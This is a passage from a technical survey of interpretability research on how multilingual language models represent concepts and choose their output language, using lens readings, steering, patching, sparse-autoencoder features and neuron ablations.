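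For a single pair of words, the exchange works as follows. Let $v_{\text{big}}$ and $v_{\text{long}}$ be the lens's directions for the two words. The researchers work out how much of each direction the state contains, $c_{\text{big}}$ and $c_{\text{long}}$, and swap the two amounts. Everything perpendicular to the two directions stays the same. Written out, this comes to a push along the difference between the words:

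$$h_{\text{new}} = h + (c_{\text{big}} - c_{\text{long}})(v_{\text{long}} - v_{\text{big}})$$

A change along English directions changed the Chinese word, so the English reading has some influence on the answer and is not just a by-product. The lens plots for Llama-2 could not show this. Gurnee and colleagues take the result as a sign that the model in some sense thinks in English in its middle layers and represents the target language separately.

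But the exchange would also work if the English vectors merely overlap with the Chinese ones. To a first approximation, it changes the lead of 长 over 大 by an amount proportional to

$$(c_{\text{big}} - c_{\text{long}})\,(v_{\text{long}} - v_{\text{big}}) \cdot (v_{\text{长}} - v_{\text{大}})$$

If the step from "big" to "long" points in roughly the same direction as the step from 大 to 长, a push along the English step also moves the Chinese words, and the model does not have to pass through an English word.

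Adding a direction for one word commonly shifts other words too. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) added lens directions for 300 words, one at a time, halfway through 19 language models. In 18 of the models, the chosen word became the most likely of 1,500 candidates in at least 92% of cases. The shifts in the other words largely followed how much their directions overlapped with the added one. The rank correlation between the shifts predicted from this overlap and the actual shifts averaged 0.70, and it was close to zero when the words were shuffled.

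Comparing the layers at which the English and Chinese directions take effect could help distinguish the readings. Gurnee and colleagues made this kind of comparison for two-step factual questions, such as the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. Swapping the unspoken intermediate ("spider" for "ant") took effect about 17% of the network's depth earlier than swapping the answer ("8" for "6"), so the intermediate did more than encode the answer. If swapping "big" for "long" also worked in earlier layers than swapping 大 for 长, the case for an English step would be stronger, although a concept that lies closer to English could still produce the same order.

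Their other experiments are evidence that the model uses word directions to reach its answers. For 90 two-step questions, they built a vector for the unstated intermediate concept without using the lens. They split it into a part that 25 word directions could reproduce and a remainder. The word part accounted for about 10–15% of the vector's variance, but swapping it changed the answer in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed the answer in 28% of cases, and in 6% when they held the word directions for the intermediate concept fixed.

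Translation also depends on these directions. Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten strongest word directions at each position over a range of layers in Claude Sonnet 4.5, except those for words the model was about to write. The model then translated worse than the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but judged sentiment and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before.

These experiments show that Claude relies on the part of its state that it could put into words. The lens has directions for words in every language in the vocabulary, so the experiments don't show that those words have to be English.

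### Chinese words on English prompts

Qwen3.6-27B shows the reverse mismatch. On English puns, jokes and lines of verse, the lens shows Chinese phrases such as 什么意思 ("what does this mean"). These phrases mostly disappear when the prompt begins with "A poem:", which identifies the kind of text. The reasoning used to conclude that Claude thinks in English would also imply that Qwen thinks in Chinese about English puns.

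Researchers tested whether these readings affect the model's output by steering against the Chinese phrases' directions. Given the sentence "A boiled egg every morning is hard to beat", the model normally points out the pun on "beat". When steered, it praised eggs as a healthy breakfast instead. Given a rhyming poem, the steered model stopped rhyming. Random directions had little or no effect, even though the researchers had separately tuned their strength to the highest at which the model stayed coherent.

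Another Chinese word, 大概率 ("most likely"), appeared on open-ended questions. Qwen normally lists several possibilities when asked where John went to get more pencils. When the researchers steered against the word, Qwen answered that he went to the stationery store.

In contrast, projecting the directions for 什么意思 and the similar phrases out of the state generally changed nothing, even though it should remove exactly what the lens had found. The researchers' explanation is that the lens direction only approximates the one the model uses, so projecting it out leaves a residue, while a negative push can be large enough to cancel the residue too.

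A small calculation shows how large the residue can be. Suppose the model uses a direction $d$, and the state contains it with strength $a$. The lens supplies a direction $v$ whose cosine with $d$ is $\rho$, and the rest of the state is perpendicular to both. After the projection, the strength along $d$ is

$$a - (a\rho)\rho = a(1 - \rho^2)$$

With a cosine of 0.5, the projection leaves three quarters of the signal. Subtracting $\beta v$ instead leaves $a - \beta\rho$, which reaches zero when $\beta = 2a$. That is four times the $0.5a$ that the projection subtracts along the same direction.

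This explanation is plausible, but a push that strong moves the state well past zero along $v$, perhaps to values that never occur in normal use. The model may then be responding to a signal against ambiguity rather than to the absence of a signal for it. The random directions rule out general damage, but they don't rule out this possibility.

A further example shows how a word can be a correct label without being the part that does the work. When Qwen calculates a least common multiple, the lens shows "gcd", for greatest common divisor. Editing the direction for "gcd" had no effect. The researchers then computed a different set of directions, one for each value of the divisor, from the average hidden states on problems with that value. For 27 and 90, whose greatest common divisor is 9, the correct answer is

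$$\frac{27 \times 90}{9} = 270$$

When researchers replaced the direction for 9 with the one for 3, the model answered 810, which is what the formula gives with a divisor of 3. "Gcd" was the correct word for the method, but other directions encoded the number the model used in the calculation.

The phrase 什么意思 probably appears in Chinese only because Qwen's vocabulary has no single token for it in English. The phrase is the clearest case for the label reading, since the model uses something close to it on prompts unrelated to Chinese.

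### English as the medium or as the label

Findings from Claude 3.5 Haiku may explain why a lens shows English words. Lindsey and colleagues found that the model uses the same features for largeness in all three languages, but these features often have stronger direct connections to "large" and "big" than to the equivalent words in the other two languages. Those words depend more on additional features that combine the meaning with the language. A lens that reads the state before those additional features act would show the English word, even if the state represented no English word. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as a multilingual representation with English as the default output.

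The sharing does not seem to need English or any other dominant language, though it should depend on English if the shared stage consisted of English words. In Bloom, the lens shows no clear language in the middle layers, yet Wu and colleagues found that the states of Chinese and English translations were more alike there than those of unrelated sentences. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) trained models on different proportions of English and found shared circuits even without a dominant language. The language that the lens shows does depend on the training text. Baichuan-2, which was trained mainly on Chinese, showed Chinese words in the middle layers on English text, the reverse of the usual pattern.

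Grammar is another difficulty for the view that models compute in English. English marks gender on little besides pronouns, so English words would be poorly suited to representing the gender of a French adjective. Brinkmann and colleagues nevertheless found features that handle it. The researchers also conclude that the common medium is concepts rather than English words, although they expect the concepts to be biased towards the way English treats them.

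Removing English features is not a conclusive test of whether a model computes in English. In Llama-3.1-8B, *LangFIR* (2026) removed the two features most specific to a language, which made the model worse at predicting text in that language and hardly affected the others. Removing the two English features had almost no effect in most layers, even on English text. This could be because the model doesn't compute in English, or because those two features don't capture the English information it uses. *LangFIR* suggests that information specific to English may be entangled with general concepts, in which case an experiment cannot cleanly remove one and keep the other.

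*Beyond Accuracy* (2026) warns that accuracy can also mislead, because editing a model's language directions can improve its reasoning scores simply by making it answer in English or Chinese. Swapping "big" for "long" does not have this problem, because the answer stayed in Chinese.

The label reading fits more of the results. It accounts for the Chinese phrases in Qwen and for sharing without a dominant language, and it can explain the exchange in Claude through overlapping vectors. The steering results of Schut and colleagues are the best evidence for computing in English, but better vector estimates from English text could also produce them. An exchange that uses only the parts of the "big" and "long" vectors that their translations lack would settle the matter. If exchanging those parts alone still turned 大 into 长, the Chinese answer would depend on something specific to English.

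## Output language: a choice made separately from the concept

When Gurnee and colleagues replaced the concept "big" with "long" inside Claude, its answer changed from 大 to 长 but stayed in Chinese. Another part of the hidden state must have kept it in Chinese. This part, the *output-language signal*, determines the language of the next word.

The output-language signal is easy to confuse with the input language, the model's knowledge of the input language, and grammar. It differs from the input language because, on the "fleur" prompt, the word to be translated is French and the answer is Chinese. It is also separate from the model's knowledge of which language it is reading, which the model can state if asked. Word order alone does not determine the output language either, because French and Italian both put most adjectives after the noun.

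These differences are hard to see in ordinary text. A French article continues in French, with French grammar, and a model that reads it could also name the language. A component active on the article might be involved in any of these behaviors, so researchers need prompts or edits that separate them.

### Right answers in the wrong language

Models sometimes give a correct answer in the wrong language. Tamo and colleagues scored Qwen-3-32B's answers to exam questions separately for correctness and for language. When the instruction and the question were in the same language, 45% of the answers were in that language and 52% were correct. When the instruction was in English and the question was in another language, only 8% of the answers were in the question's language, yet 60.5% were correct. The model evidently understood the questions, but its output language apparently depended more on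 the instruction.

Tamo and colleagues then retrained only the last few layers, which hold 3–5% of the parameters. More than 98% of the answers came out in the intended language, with no loss of accuracy, and retraining the whole model did no better. They conclude that the last layers control the output language. But training can give layers a new function, so the result only shows that these layers are able to control it. Patching is better evidence because it leaves the weights unchanged.

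### Four replacements for one hidden state

In Gemma-3-4B, as Qian and Scherrer's layer map showed, the output turns English one layer before the content of the sentence arrives. To distinguish a signal for language from one for content, they replaced the last hidden state of a poor translation with each of the following:

- the state from a good translation of the same sentence into another language
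- the state from a good translation of a different sentence
- the average state over all the good translations
- the poor run's own state plus the difference between the average good state and the average poor one

If the content of the sentence matters, the state from the same sentence should work best. For pairs in which the good translations were into English, the overlap with the correct English translation rose by these amounts, on a scale of 0 to 100:

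| Replacement | At layer 15 | At layer 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Same sentence | 8.0 | 28.5 |
| Different sentence | 7.8 | 28.5 |
| Average | 5.8 | 31.8 |
| Own state plus difference | 6.7 | 29.4 |

At layer 16, a state from the wrong sentence pushed the model towards English as effectively as one from the right sentence. The model could still take the content from earlier positions in the prompt, much as Llama-2 took the concept of a lemon from "citron" when it answered "limone". Adding one fixed difference vector also worked, so the push towards English is roughly the same for every sentence.

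At layer 17, the gain from copying the state of the same sentence became larger than the gain from a different sentence, at 36.1 compared with 31.8. The change was clearer in a multiple-choice reading test, where the answers are single letters and so don't depend on the output language. Copying the state from a run that answered the same question correctly in another language gave 22% correct answers at layer 16 and 71% at layer 17. Copying states from other questions never gave results much better than guessing.

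There is less evidence that the target language is fixed as late as layer 24. Patching in states from translations into English or German changed the language of 68–94% of the outputs, and the change took effect at layers 15 to 17. A state from a Swedish translation turned only 12% of the outputs in Nynorsk, a written form of Norwegian, into Swedish, and Russian replaced Ukrainian in 8%. The layer 24 estimate is therefore based on the few outputs that changed. The patch worked more often for less similar languages, such as in 44% of cases from Khmer to Chinese.

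However, logit lens results support the view that the output language is chosen in late layers. When Gemma translated from English into Russian, Cyrillic tokens had at most 10% of the probability up to layer 23, then 38% at layer 24 and 97% at the last layer. When it translated into Nynorsk, the probability of English function words rose from 1% at layer 16 to 47% at layer 22, then fell to almost zero. Some of those English words may have been copied from the source text, which was in English.

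Patching rarely turned Nynorsk into Swedish, possibly because the prompt names the target language and gives five example translations. Later layers can still access this information through attention, even when a researcher patches the last position. Qian and Scherrer also caution that a failed patch at this position does not mean the signal is absent from the model.

Language and content separate less clearly in some cases. In Llama-3.1-8B, the switch to English builds up over layers 10 to 13, and by layer 13 the state from the right sentence already has a slight advantage. When the poor translation was into Kashmiri, which Gemma can hardly write, all the replacements took effect together at layer 17, with no gap between language and content.

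### Word order before vocabulary

Languages differ in word order as well as in vocabulary. *Separating Syntax from Language* examines whether a model determines the two separately. One of its prompts asks for the French translation of "I saw the green car" and ends with "J'ai vu la". The next word should be "voiture" (car), because French puts this noun before its adjective. Another prompt asks for the Dutch translation of "I saw the red chair" and ends with "Ik zag de". Here the next word should be "rode" (red).

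The researchers copied the last state from the Dutch run into the French run of Llama-3-8B, one layer at a time:

| Layer of the exchange | Likeliest next word | Word order | Language | Content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 13 | "voiture" | French | French | green car |
| 14–16 | "verte" | Dutch | French | green car |
| 17–18 | "groene" | Dutch | Dutch | green car |
| from 19 | "rode" | Dutch | Dutch | red chair |

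"Verte" is French for "green", but it appears where only Dutch would put an adjective. So at layer 14, the copied state determines the word order but not yet the language or the content.

The researchers repeated this with three models and three constructions: adjectives and nouns, verbs and objects, and modal verbs. In eight of the nine combinations, word order switched first on average, then language, then content. In the ninth, verbs and objects in Llama-3, word order and language switched at the same layer.

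The separate step for word order is small, though. Copying a state raised the probability of words like "verte" by at most 10 percentage points on average, and by no more than 2 in mGPT, a small model trained on a balanced mixture of languages. The probability of words like "groene", with both the order and the language changed, rose by up to 52 points.

The logit lens gave a clearer result. When Llama-3 translated the German "den roten Apfel" (the red apple) into French, its middle layers favoured "apple" over "red", because "pomme" comes before the adjective in French. When it translated from French into German, they favoured the English adjective. If the model had first composed the English phrase and then translated it, the adjective should have come first in both directions. The English words decoded from the middle layers therefore already follow the word order of the target language.

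Word order depends on the target language, so Llama-3 must have some information about the target by layer 14, three layers before the copied state changes the language of the word. Perhaps different components use this information at different depths. The copied state may also contain something simpler than word order, such as that an adjective comes next.

In Llama-3, one attention head in layer 14 had a strong influence on word order. The researchers replaced its output with its average output for another target language. Little changed if the two languages had the same word order. If the order differed, the probabilities shifted towards the other part of speech, but words from the other language did not become more likely. The effect was small, as expected from a single head, and it was absent when the model was translating into German. The head apparently affects grammar but not vocabulary.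 However, if the prompts used for an average all need an adjective next, that average could simply encode "adjective next", so the experiment does not show that the head represents word order itself.

### Features for a single language

Features from sparse autoencoders make it possible to look for the language signal itself. Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Language-Specific Features in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, ran the same 100 sentences in ten languages through Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. For each feature $s$ and language $L$ they computed

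$$\nu_s^L = \mu_s^L - \gamma_s^L$$

where $\mu_s^L$ is the feature's average activation on text in language $L$ and $\gamma_s^L$ is its average over the other nine languages. The sentences are translations of one another, so differences in topic largely cancel out. In most languages, one feature had a much higher score than all others.

These features respond to individual words and also to the language of the surrounding text, which is usually the best guide to the language of the next word. When a Spanish sentence ended in a French or Korean noun, the Spanish feature was more active on that noun than when the noun stood alone, and the feature for the noun's own language was less active. The effect was stronger for French nouns than for Korean ones.

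Deng and colleagues then removed a language's two highest-scoring features from the hidden states. The model became much worse at predicting text in that language but changed little in the others. French was a partial exception. In six layers of the smaller Gemma-2, one of the two French features was also among the top two for Spanish, and removing it harmed Spanish as well. In some layers, removing both French features at once harmed French more than the two separate removals added together, which suggests that each feature can partly compensate for the loss of the other.

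This shows that the model needs these features for French, but not whether it needs them to read French, to write it, or both. Predicting French text requires both abilities, so the loss would rise if either got worse.

Deng and colleagues came closer to isolating the choice of output language by steering. They took the difference between the average hidden states on texts in two languages and added this vector to the hidden states while the model continued a text in one of them. The model then continued in the other language in 76–95% of cases, depending on the model and the language. However, they added the vector at every position, including those of the original text, so the model may have processed that text as if it were in the other language and continued in the apparent language of the input.

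### Changing the language with one feature

A whole steering vector is not always necessary. In Chou, Liu and colleagues (2025), *Causal Language Control in Multilingual Transformers via Sparse Feature Steering*, a single feature was often enough. They compared the feature activations of Gemma-2-9B on 1,000 English sentences and their translations, picked the features with the largest differences, and raised one of them by that difference in one layer. After the English words "Artificial intelligence is important because", the model then carried on in fluent Chinese, Japanese, Spanish or French. They tested this on 500 English prompts and compared it with an ordinary request for the language:

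| Share of outputs in the target language | Chinese | Japanese | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature raised | 97.8% | 93.8% | 88.8% | 85.2% |
| Request in the prompt | 35.6% | 59.8% | 78.6% | 62.6% |

The comparison somewhat favors the feature, because Chou and colleagues tried three features in every layer and reported the best result, while the request was a single fixed sentence in front of an English text, given to a different version of the model. Still, success rates this high can't come from picking the best of a few lucky results.

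The outputs also stayed on topic. Their similarity in meaning to the English prompt was between 0.40 and 0.51, and two unsteered English outputs for the same prompt had a similarity of 0.46 to each other. These are different comparisons, so the numbers do not show that the steered model would have produced the same content in English.

Steering had little effect in early layers. For Spanish and French, it preserved the meaning best in layers 29 to 36 of 42, which agrees with the late commitment in Gemma-3. In layer 29, one attention head contributed far more than the others to each language's feature, but only when the input was in that language. This head probably helps carry information about the language of earlier text to the current position. Chou and colleagues measured the head's contribution without altering the head, so they did not test whether steering depends on it.

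Qian and Scherrer got the opposite result with features in Gemma-3-4B. At the layer where the output turns English, replacing the whole state or adding the average difference produced English in 76–97% of cases. Adding features for English, removing those for the original target language, or doing both produced English in only 0–5% of cases, even at four times the normal strength. For Nynorsk and Swedish, a few features captured over 90% of the difference between the average states, yet changing them did not change the output language either.

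The two studies may not conflict. Qian and Scherrer edited one position, and only while the model was generating its first token. Their prompts also named a target language and contained examples of it, which worked against the edit. Chou and colleagues' prompts contained no request for English, so the feature only had to overcome the model's tendency to continue in the language of the prompt. The studies also used different models and autoencoders.

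They failed with English partly because the 50 best features at layers 15 and 16 captured only about half of the direction that turns the output into English, compared with 80% at layer 13. A signal can thus control the output language even when no small set of features captures it. Editing a feature that marks a language can also fail to change the output language at the position where the edit is made.

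### Where the late layers get the language from

*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* traces the language signal back through the network. It covers models with 68 and 177 million parameters, trained for the study on English, German, French, Arabic and Chinese, as well as Llama-3.2-1B. Features of a cross-layer transcoder can contribute to the outputs of all later feed-forward blocks, which makes it easier to follow an influence across many layers.

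For each feature $f$ they counted the text samples in each language that activated it. If $p_\ell$ is the share of these samples that are in language $\ell$, then

$$H(f) = -\sum_\ell p_\ell(f) \log p_\ell(f)$$

is zero for a feature that responds to one language and highest for one that responds equally often to all five. In the 12-layer models, the average rose from the early to the middle layers and fell again towards the end. The late layers contained a small number of features that were active on at least half of all tokens in their language.

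Much of the input to these late features came directly from early features and the vectors of the input tokens. The model does not seem to recompute the language from the shared representation in its middle layers.

To test the late features, the researchers set one language's features to zero and added another's at the activations those features had on a translated prompt. Words in the new language rose considerably in the ranking, but to put the right word first, the researchers usually had to change more features or adjust the strength of the edit.

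Most of these prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about the four seasons, required an answer in the language of the prompt. The traces therefore show how a model answers in the input language by default, which a translation prompt has to override. Consistent with this, Lindsey and colleagues changed the language of Claude 3.5 Haiku's answer by swapping early features that detect the language of the prompt. In the small models, some early features indicated the output language, for instance after the opening quotation mark in a question about opposites, but such features were not found consistently.

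A model's dominant language had fewer of these very active features than its other languages did. That would make sense if English is the default output and only switching to another language takes a strong signal.

### Why changing neurons does less

Researchers have also looked for *language neurons*, single numbers inside the feed-forward networks that are active mainly for one language. In *Can Language Neuron Intervention Reduce Non-Target Language Output?*, Xie, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested whether editing these neurons helps in realistic conditions, where the model has been trained to follow instructions and the prompt states the desired language. On average, the edits reduced output in unwanted languages by 0.83% and improved performance by 0.1%, but the results varied between models and tasks.

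They found two reasons. Editing the neurons changed the content along with the language, so any improvement in producing the target language lowered the quality of the text. The edits also made words in the target language more probable, but usually not enough to rank first, so a model that always picks the most probable token would usually write the same text as before.

Individual neurons often combine language with something else. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, describe a neuron in layer 30 of Llama-3.1-8B that takes positive values on the English pronoun "it" and negative values on various Russian nouns and pronouns. Changing this neuron would affect pronouns as well as the choice between English and Russian. Another neuron, in layer 29, responds before forms of "to be" in several languages.

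A single neuron can still have a large effect on other kinds of answer. Arora and colleagues changed one neuron in layer 23 and made the model name the state instead of its capital on most of 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Xie and colleagues' weak results make it unlikely that one neuron controls the output language in this way. Chou and colleagues' single feature doesn't contradict this, because a feature is a direction that can involve all 3,584 numbers in the hidden state.

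### Naming a language and writing in it

A model may represent the language of a text without using that information to choose its own words. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues compared representing the language with using it in this way, by giving Claude the same passage after different questions.

One passage stopped where the grammar called for an adjective. When Claude had to supply the next word, it gave "unacceptable", and the Jacobian lens did not show "adjective" anywhere in the passage. When Claude had to name the part of speech instead, the lens showed words for "adjective" at three positions.

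With the Spanish passage, exchanging the direction for "Spanish" with the one for "French" changed which language Claude said the passage was in, but Claude still continued it in Spanish. Naming the language therefore depended on those two directions, while the continuation could rely on what the exchange left unchanged.

Another experiment supports the first half of this. Claude had to think of an item from a category, such as a language, a country or an animal, and then name it. Gurnee and colleagues split the vector for each item into a part made up of 16 word directions and a remainder. The word part typically accounted for only 6–7% of the vector's variance. Swapping it for another item's word part put the new item among Claude's five most likely answers in 59% of cases. Swapping the remainder, with an edit of the same size, did so in 5%.

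A signal for continuing in Spanish could survive the exchange in several places. The passage consists of Spanish words, and later layers can read their hidden states through attention without needing a name for the language. If Claude resembles the small models with cross-layer transcoders, its late language features also take much of their input from the tokens and early layers rather than from the word "Spanish".

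In contrast, Deng and colleagues' steering vector, which is the difference between the average states for two languages, affected both uses. It made the model continue in the new language and made it more likely to name that language when asked what it was reading. An average difference contains everything that distinguishes texts in the two languages, including the languages' names and the features that control the output.

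The Spanish passage shows that the language Claude names can change while its output language stays the same, but not that the reverse is possible. Testing the reverse would require steering Claude into French and then asking which language the original passage was in.

The language's name may also matter more when the model translates than when it continues a passage. Every word of a Spanish passage is an example of the language to use, but a prompt that asks for a French translation of an English sentence may identify the target language only by name. Swapping "French" for "German" inside the model on such a prompt would show whether the output-language signal then depends on the same direction the model uses to name a language.

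## Competition between translations: how weakening one word form lets another through

If a model represents the output language separately from the concept, a researcher can weaken the language signal without replacing it. The model still has to produce a token, and the most likely token may now express the same concept in another language.

### What translations share in their scores

If the final hidden state is roughly a concept part plus a language part, as the averaging experiments suggested, each word's logit is a sum as well:

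$$z_w \approx c_w + l_w$$

Here $c_w$ is what the concept part contributes to word $w$, and $l_w$ is what the language part contributes. Suppose a model is translating "love" into Spanish. The concept part raises "amor" and "love" by similar amounts, because both words express it. The language part raises "amor", and it also raises "rojo", the Spanish word for "red", but it does little for "love". The odds between the two translations are

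$$\frac{P(\text{amor})}{P(\text{love})} = e^{(c_{\text{amor}} - c_{\text{love}}) + (l_{\text{amor}} - l_{\text{love}})}$$

If the concept contributes equally to both words, the first bracket is zero and the choice between them depends only on the language part. "Amor" and "rojo" are both Spanish, so the choice between them depends on the concept part instead.

*Exploring Language-Agnosticity in Function Vectors* (2026) offers some evidence for such a shared contribution. A function vector is a direction that makes a model carry out a task, in this case translation. Adding one such vector raised the correct translations in several target languages, and removing it lowered them in the ranking. This evidence is indirect because the vector represents a task rather than a concept like LOVE.

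Softmax makes the translations rivals, so weakening one helps the others. If a word with probability $p$ loses $\delta$ logits and nothing else changes, the probability of every other word is multiplied by

$$\frac{1}{1 - p + p\,e^{-\delta}}$$

The factor is the same for all the other words, so their order stays the same. If the weakened word drops out of first place, the word that was second replaces it.

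### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented, and the vocabulary has only three words. The concept LOVE contributes 6 to "amor" and to "love". The Spanish signal contributes 3 to "amor" and to "rojo". "Love" gets another 1 because the model leans slightly towards English in general.

| Edit | Logits of "amor", "love", "rojo" | Probabilities | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 9, 7, 3 | 0.88, 0.12, 0.00 | "amor" |
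| Spanish contribution of 3 removed | 6, 7, 0 | 0.27, 0.73, 0.00 | "love" |
| concept contribution of 6 removed | 3, 1, 3 | 0.47, 0.06, 0.47 | "amor" and "rojo" tie |
| "amor" alone lowered by 4 | 5, 7, 3 | 0.12, 0.87, 0.02 | "love" |

Without the concept, "amor" has no advantage over any other Spanish word. A real vocabulary contains thousands of Spanish words, so each would get a small share of the probability, and no translation of "love" would be the most likely output.

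An edit also has to be larger than the top word's lead to change the answer. "Amor" leads by 2, so removing 1 from the Spanish contribution leaves it in first place with a probability of 0.73. Xie and colleagues' edits to language neurons may have seldom changed the text because they were smaller than the lead.

The example leaves out a lot. Later layers can amplify an edit made in a middle layer or compensate for it. A real Spanish signal may also lower the scores of English words while raising those of Spanish words.

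### "Love" and "red" in three languages

Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, performed both kinds of removal in a real model, Gemma-2-2B. They linked two sparse-autoencoder features in neighbouring layers if their activations across the tokens of a prompt had a correlation above 0.9, and dropped features that are active on more than 1% of ordinary text. Each remaining connected group was a component. They then chose by hand the components that stood for each of 11 English words and for Spanish, French and German as target languages.

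Next they asked the model for the Spanish, French or German word for an English one, and set all the features of a component to zero. These are some of the likeliest tokens before and after:

| Request | Before | Language component removed | Word component removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "love" in Spanish | "Amor" 41%, "amor" 19% | "Love" 42%, "love" 14% | quotation mark 5.9%, "El" 4.9% |
| "love" in French | "Amour" 35%, "amour" 26% | "Love" 42%, "love" 10% | "Le" 15%, "La" 6.4% |
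| "love" in German | "Liebe" 66%, "Lie" 4.8% | "love" 16%, "Liebe" 13% | "Du" 9.0%, quotation mark 6.6% |
| "red" in Spanish | "rojo" 38%, "Rojo" 34% | "Red" 27%, "red" 15% | "La" 3.5%, "El" 2.8% |
| "red" in French | "Rouge" 43%, "rouge" 31% | "Red" 36%, "red" 19% | "La" 4.2%, "Le" 2.7% |
| "red" in German | "Rot" 51%, "rot" 28% | "red" 30%, "Red" 17% | quotation mark 4.6%, "Sch" 2.8% |

When the word component was removed, the model still predicted words in the right language, but the probability was spread over articles and other common words, as in the third row of the invented example. Removing the language component made the English word more probable than its translation every time, though for "love" in German the margin over "Liebe" was small.

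A simpler explanation for the English words is that they were already in the prompt. Deng, Hu and colleagues describe the result as the model repeating the input word, and they saw the same thing in an English-only task. Asked to capitalise "break", the model favoured "Break" over "break" by 22% to 13%, but without the component for capitalising, it favoured "break" by 20% to 7%.

The last row of the table is harder to explain by repetition. When the model lost the German component, "rojo" (6.1%), "Rojo" (4.3%) and "rouge" (3.7%) also appeared. Before the edit, each could have had at most 2%. The prompt neither contained nor asked for Spanish or French, so the concept must have been supporting these words.

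The figures also show that the edit did more than take away support for the target language. For "love" in Spanish, the four forms "Amor", "amor", "Amo" and "amo" had 72% between them, and "Love" had at most 2.9%. If the edit had deleted those four forms and changed nothing else, "Love" could have risen to

$$\frac{0.029}{1 - 0.721} \approx 10\%$$

at most. It reached 42%. Perhaps the Spanish component normally holds English words down, or perhaps a model with no instruction to translate tends to repeat the word it was given. The table can't separate the two.

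By the same arithmetic, blocking "Amor" alone would not bring out English, because the next most likely word, "amor", would rise to about 32%. In a real vocabulary, a word's nearest competitors are usually its spelling variants and synonyms, so an edit has to weaken all of them before a word from another language can become the most likely output.

In a further experiment, Deng, Hu and colleagues removed the component for one language and strengthened the component for another. When they removed French and strengthened German, a request for "love" in French produced "Liebe" with 68% probability. Across all words and languages, such edits produced the right word in the new language 98% of the time.

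Changing the word was less reliable, succeeding 75% of the time. When the researchers removed the component for "fish" and strengthened the one for "here", the model gave the Spanish and German words for "sea". When they strengthened "run" instead, it gave the Spanish word for "river". Other features related to water had apparently remained active and combined with the new word. Such failures could easily be mistaken for loose translations.

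The edits did little general damage. With translation components removed, the model still correctly answered all the questions about countries and English verbs, and correctly completed 83% of the translations that the edit did not target. Each edit also replaced the hidden states with the autoencoders' imperfect reconstructions, but this can't have caused the switch to English, because the runs without the word component went through the same replacement and did not switch.

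### Switching off the neurons that lead in and out

A second experiment had models write longer texts, sometimes with no English in the prompt. Tezuka and Inoue (2025), in *The Transfer Neurons Hypothesis*, proposed that certain neurons move hidden states between a language-specific region and one that all languages share. Type-1 neurons, which they looked for in layers 1 to 20, move the state into the shared region. Type-2 neurons, in layers 21 to 32, move it back out towards the output language.

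To find them, they measured how much closer each neuron brings the hidden state to the centre $C$ of the region in question:

$$\text{score} = \text{mean}\left[\cos(h + a v,\, C) - \cos(h,\, C)\right]$$

Here $h$ is the state just before the feed-forward network, $a$ is the neuron's activation and $v$ is the vector the neuron adds. The average is over 1,000 sentences. They defined the shared region as the midpoint between English sentences and their translations, which assumes from the start that it lies towards English.

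They then switched off the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons of one type, about 0.2% of all neurons, in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Aya Expanse-8B. The languages were Japanese, Korean, Dutch and Italian.

Without the type-1 neurons, the models lost much of their ability to answer at all. Llama-3's score on a Japanese exam fell from 20% to zero. Switching off 1,000 random neurons in the same layers barely changed its score. Mistral's score fell from 17.5% to 7%, and Aya's from 26% to 17%. When asked to write emails, stories and short essays, Llama-3 produced gibberish in every language. Mistral and Aya repeated themselves more and their writing became less varied, but it stayed mostly coherent.

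Switching off the type-2 neurons again made Llama-3 write gibberish for many prompts, but for some it wrote coherent text in another language. A Japanese prompt about apologising for a missed deadline, for instance, produced an apology in English. Mistral responded in English to an Italian request for a complaint about damaged goods. Aya answered a Japanese question about climate change in Chinese, and a Korean question about overpopulation in a mixture that Tezuka and Inoue class as Korean and Japanese.

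This fits the idea that type-1 neurons help build the concept and type-2 neurons help put it into a particular language. The model could then still express the meaning in another language after losing the type-2 neurons, but not after losing the type-1 neurons. The Chinese answer is the most useful example, because a simple fallback to English would not have produced it. Like the original Japanese answer, it gives burning fossil fuels and deforestation as the main causes.

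Script may have helped, though. The Chinese answer writes "climate change" with the same four characters as the Japanese question, but in their traditional forms. Korean can also be written in Chinese characters, so part of the Korean mixture may be a change of script rather than language.

The edit sometimes changed a text's content as well as its language. Before the edit, Mistral wrongly answered the Italian request with the seller's apology. With the type-2 neurons turned off, it wrote the buyer's complaint, as requested.

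Tezuka and Inoue judged 50 texts per language themselves, using machine translation for the languages they do not know well. They compared these texts with ones from the unedited model, but not with texts it wrote with random neurons switched off. The samples show that coherent switches happen, but are weak evidence of how often they happen or how specific the switches are to these neurons.

### Blocking words at the output

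Both of these experiments changed hidden states, which can have side effects in later layers. *Language Confusion Gate* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) left the hidden states unchanged and blocked words at the very end, which makes it the closest real counterpart to lowering only "amor". Its aim was to stop models from occasionally slipping into the wrong language, for example by putting Chinese characters into a Hebrew sentence.

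At points in Qwen3-8B's output where a token from another language was among the candidates, that token was the most likely one 57% of the time. A token in the right language was among the top three 99% of the time, so when the other-language token ranked first, one in the right language was usually second or third.

Their remedy is a small network that takes the final hidden state as input and selects which groups of scripts may come next. Tokens from the other groups are blocked. In a translation test with a larger Qwen3 model, this cut the share of outputs with stray Latin letters from 4.4% to 0.4%, and the share with stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 1% to zero. Performance on the tasks did not suffer, so most of the replacement tokens must have been acceptable words as well as being in the right language.

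The same study shows that words in some languages compete more strongly because their unembedding rows are longer, and a word's logit depends on the row's length as well as its direction. In Qwen3-8B, 10.7% of Chinese and Japanese tokens were among the 5% of tokens with the longest rows, compared with 4.6% of tokens in Latin script and 0.14% of those in scripts with less training text. When one word drops out, its replacement is therefore more likely to come from a language with a lot of training text. Row length can't explain every slip between languages, since English and Chinese both have many long rows and models still confuse them.

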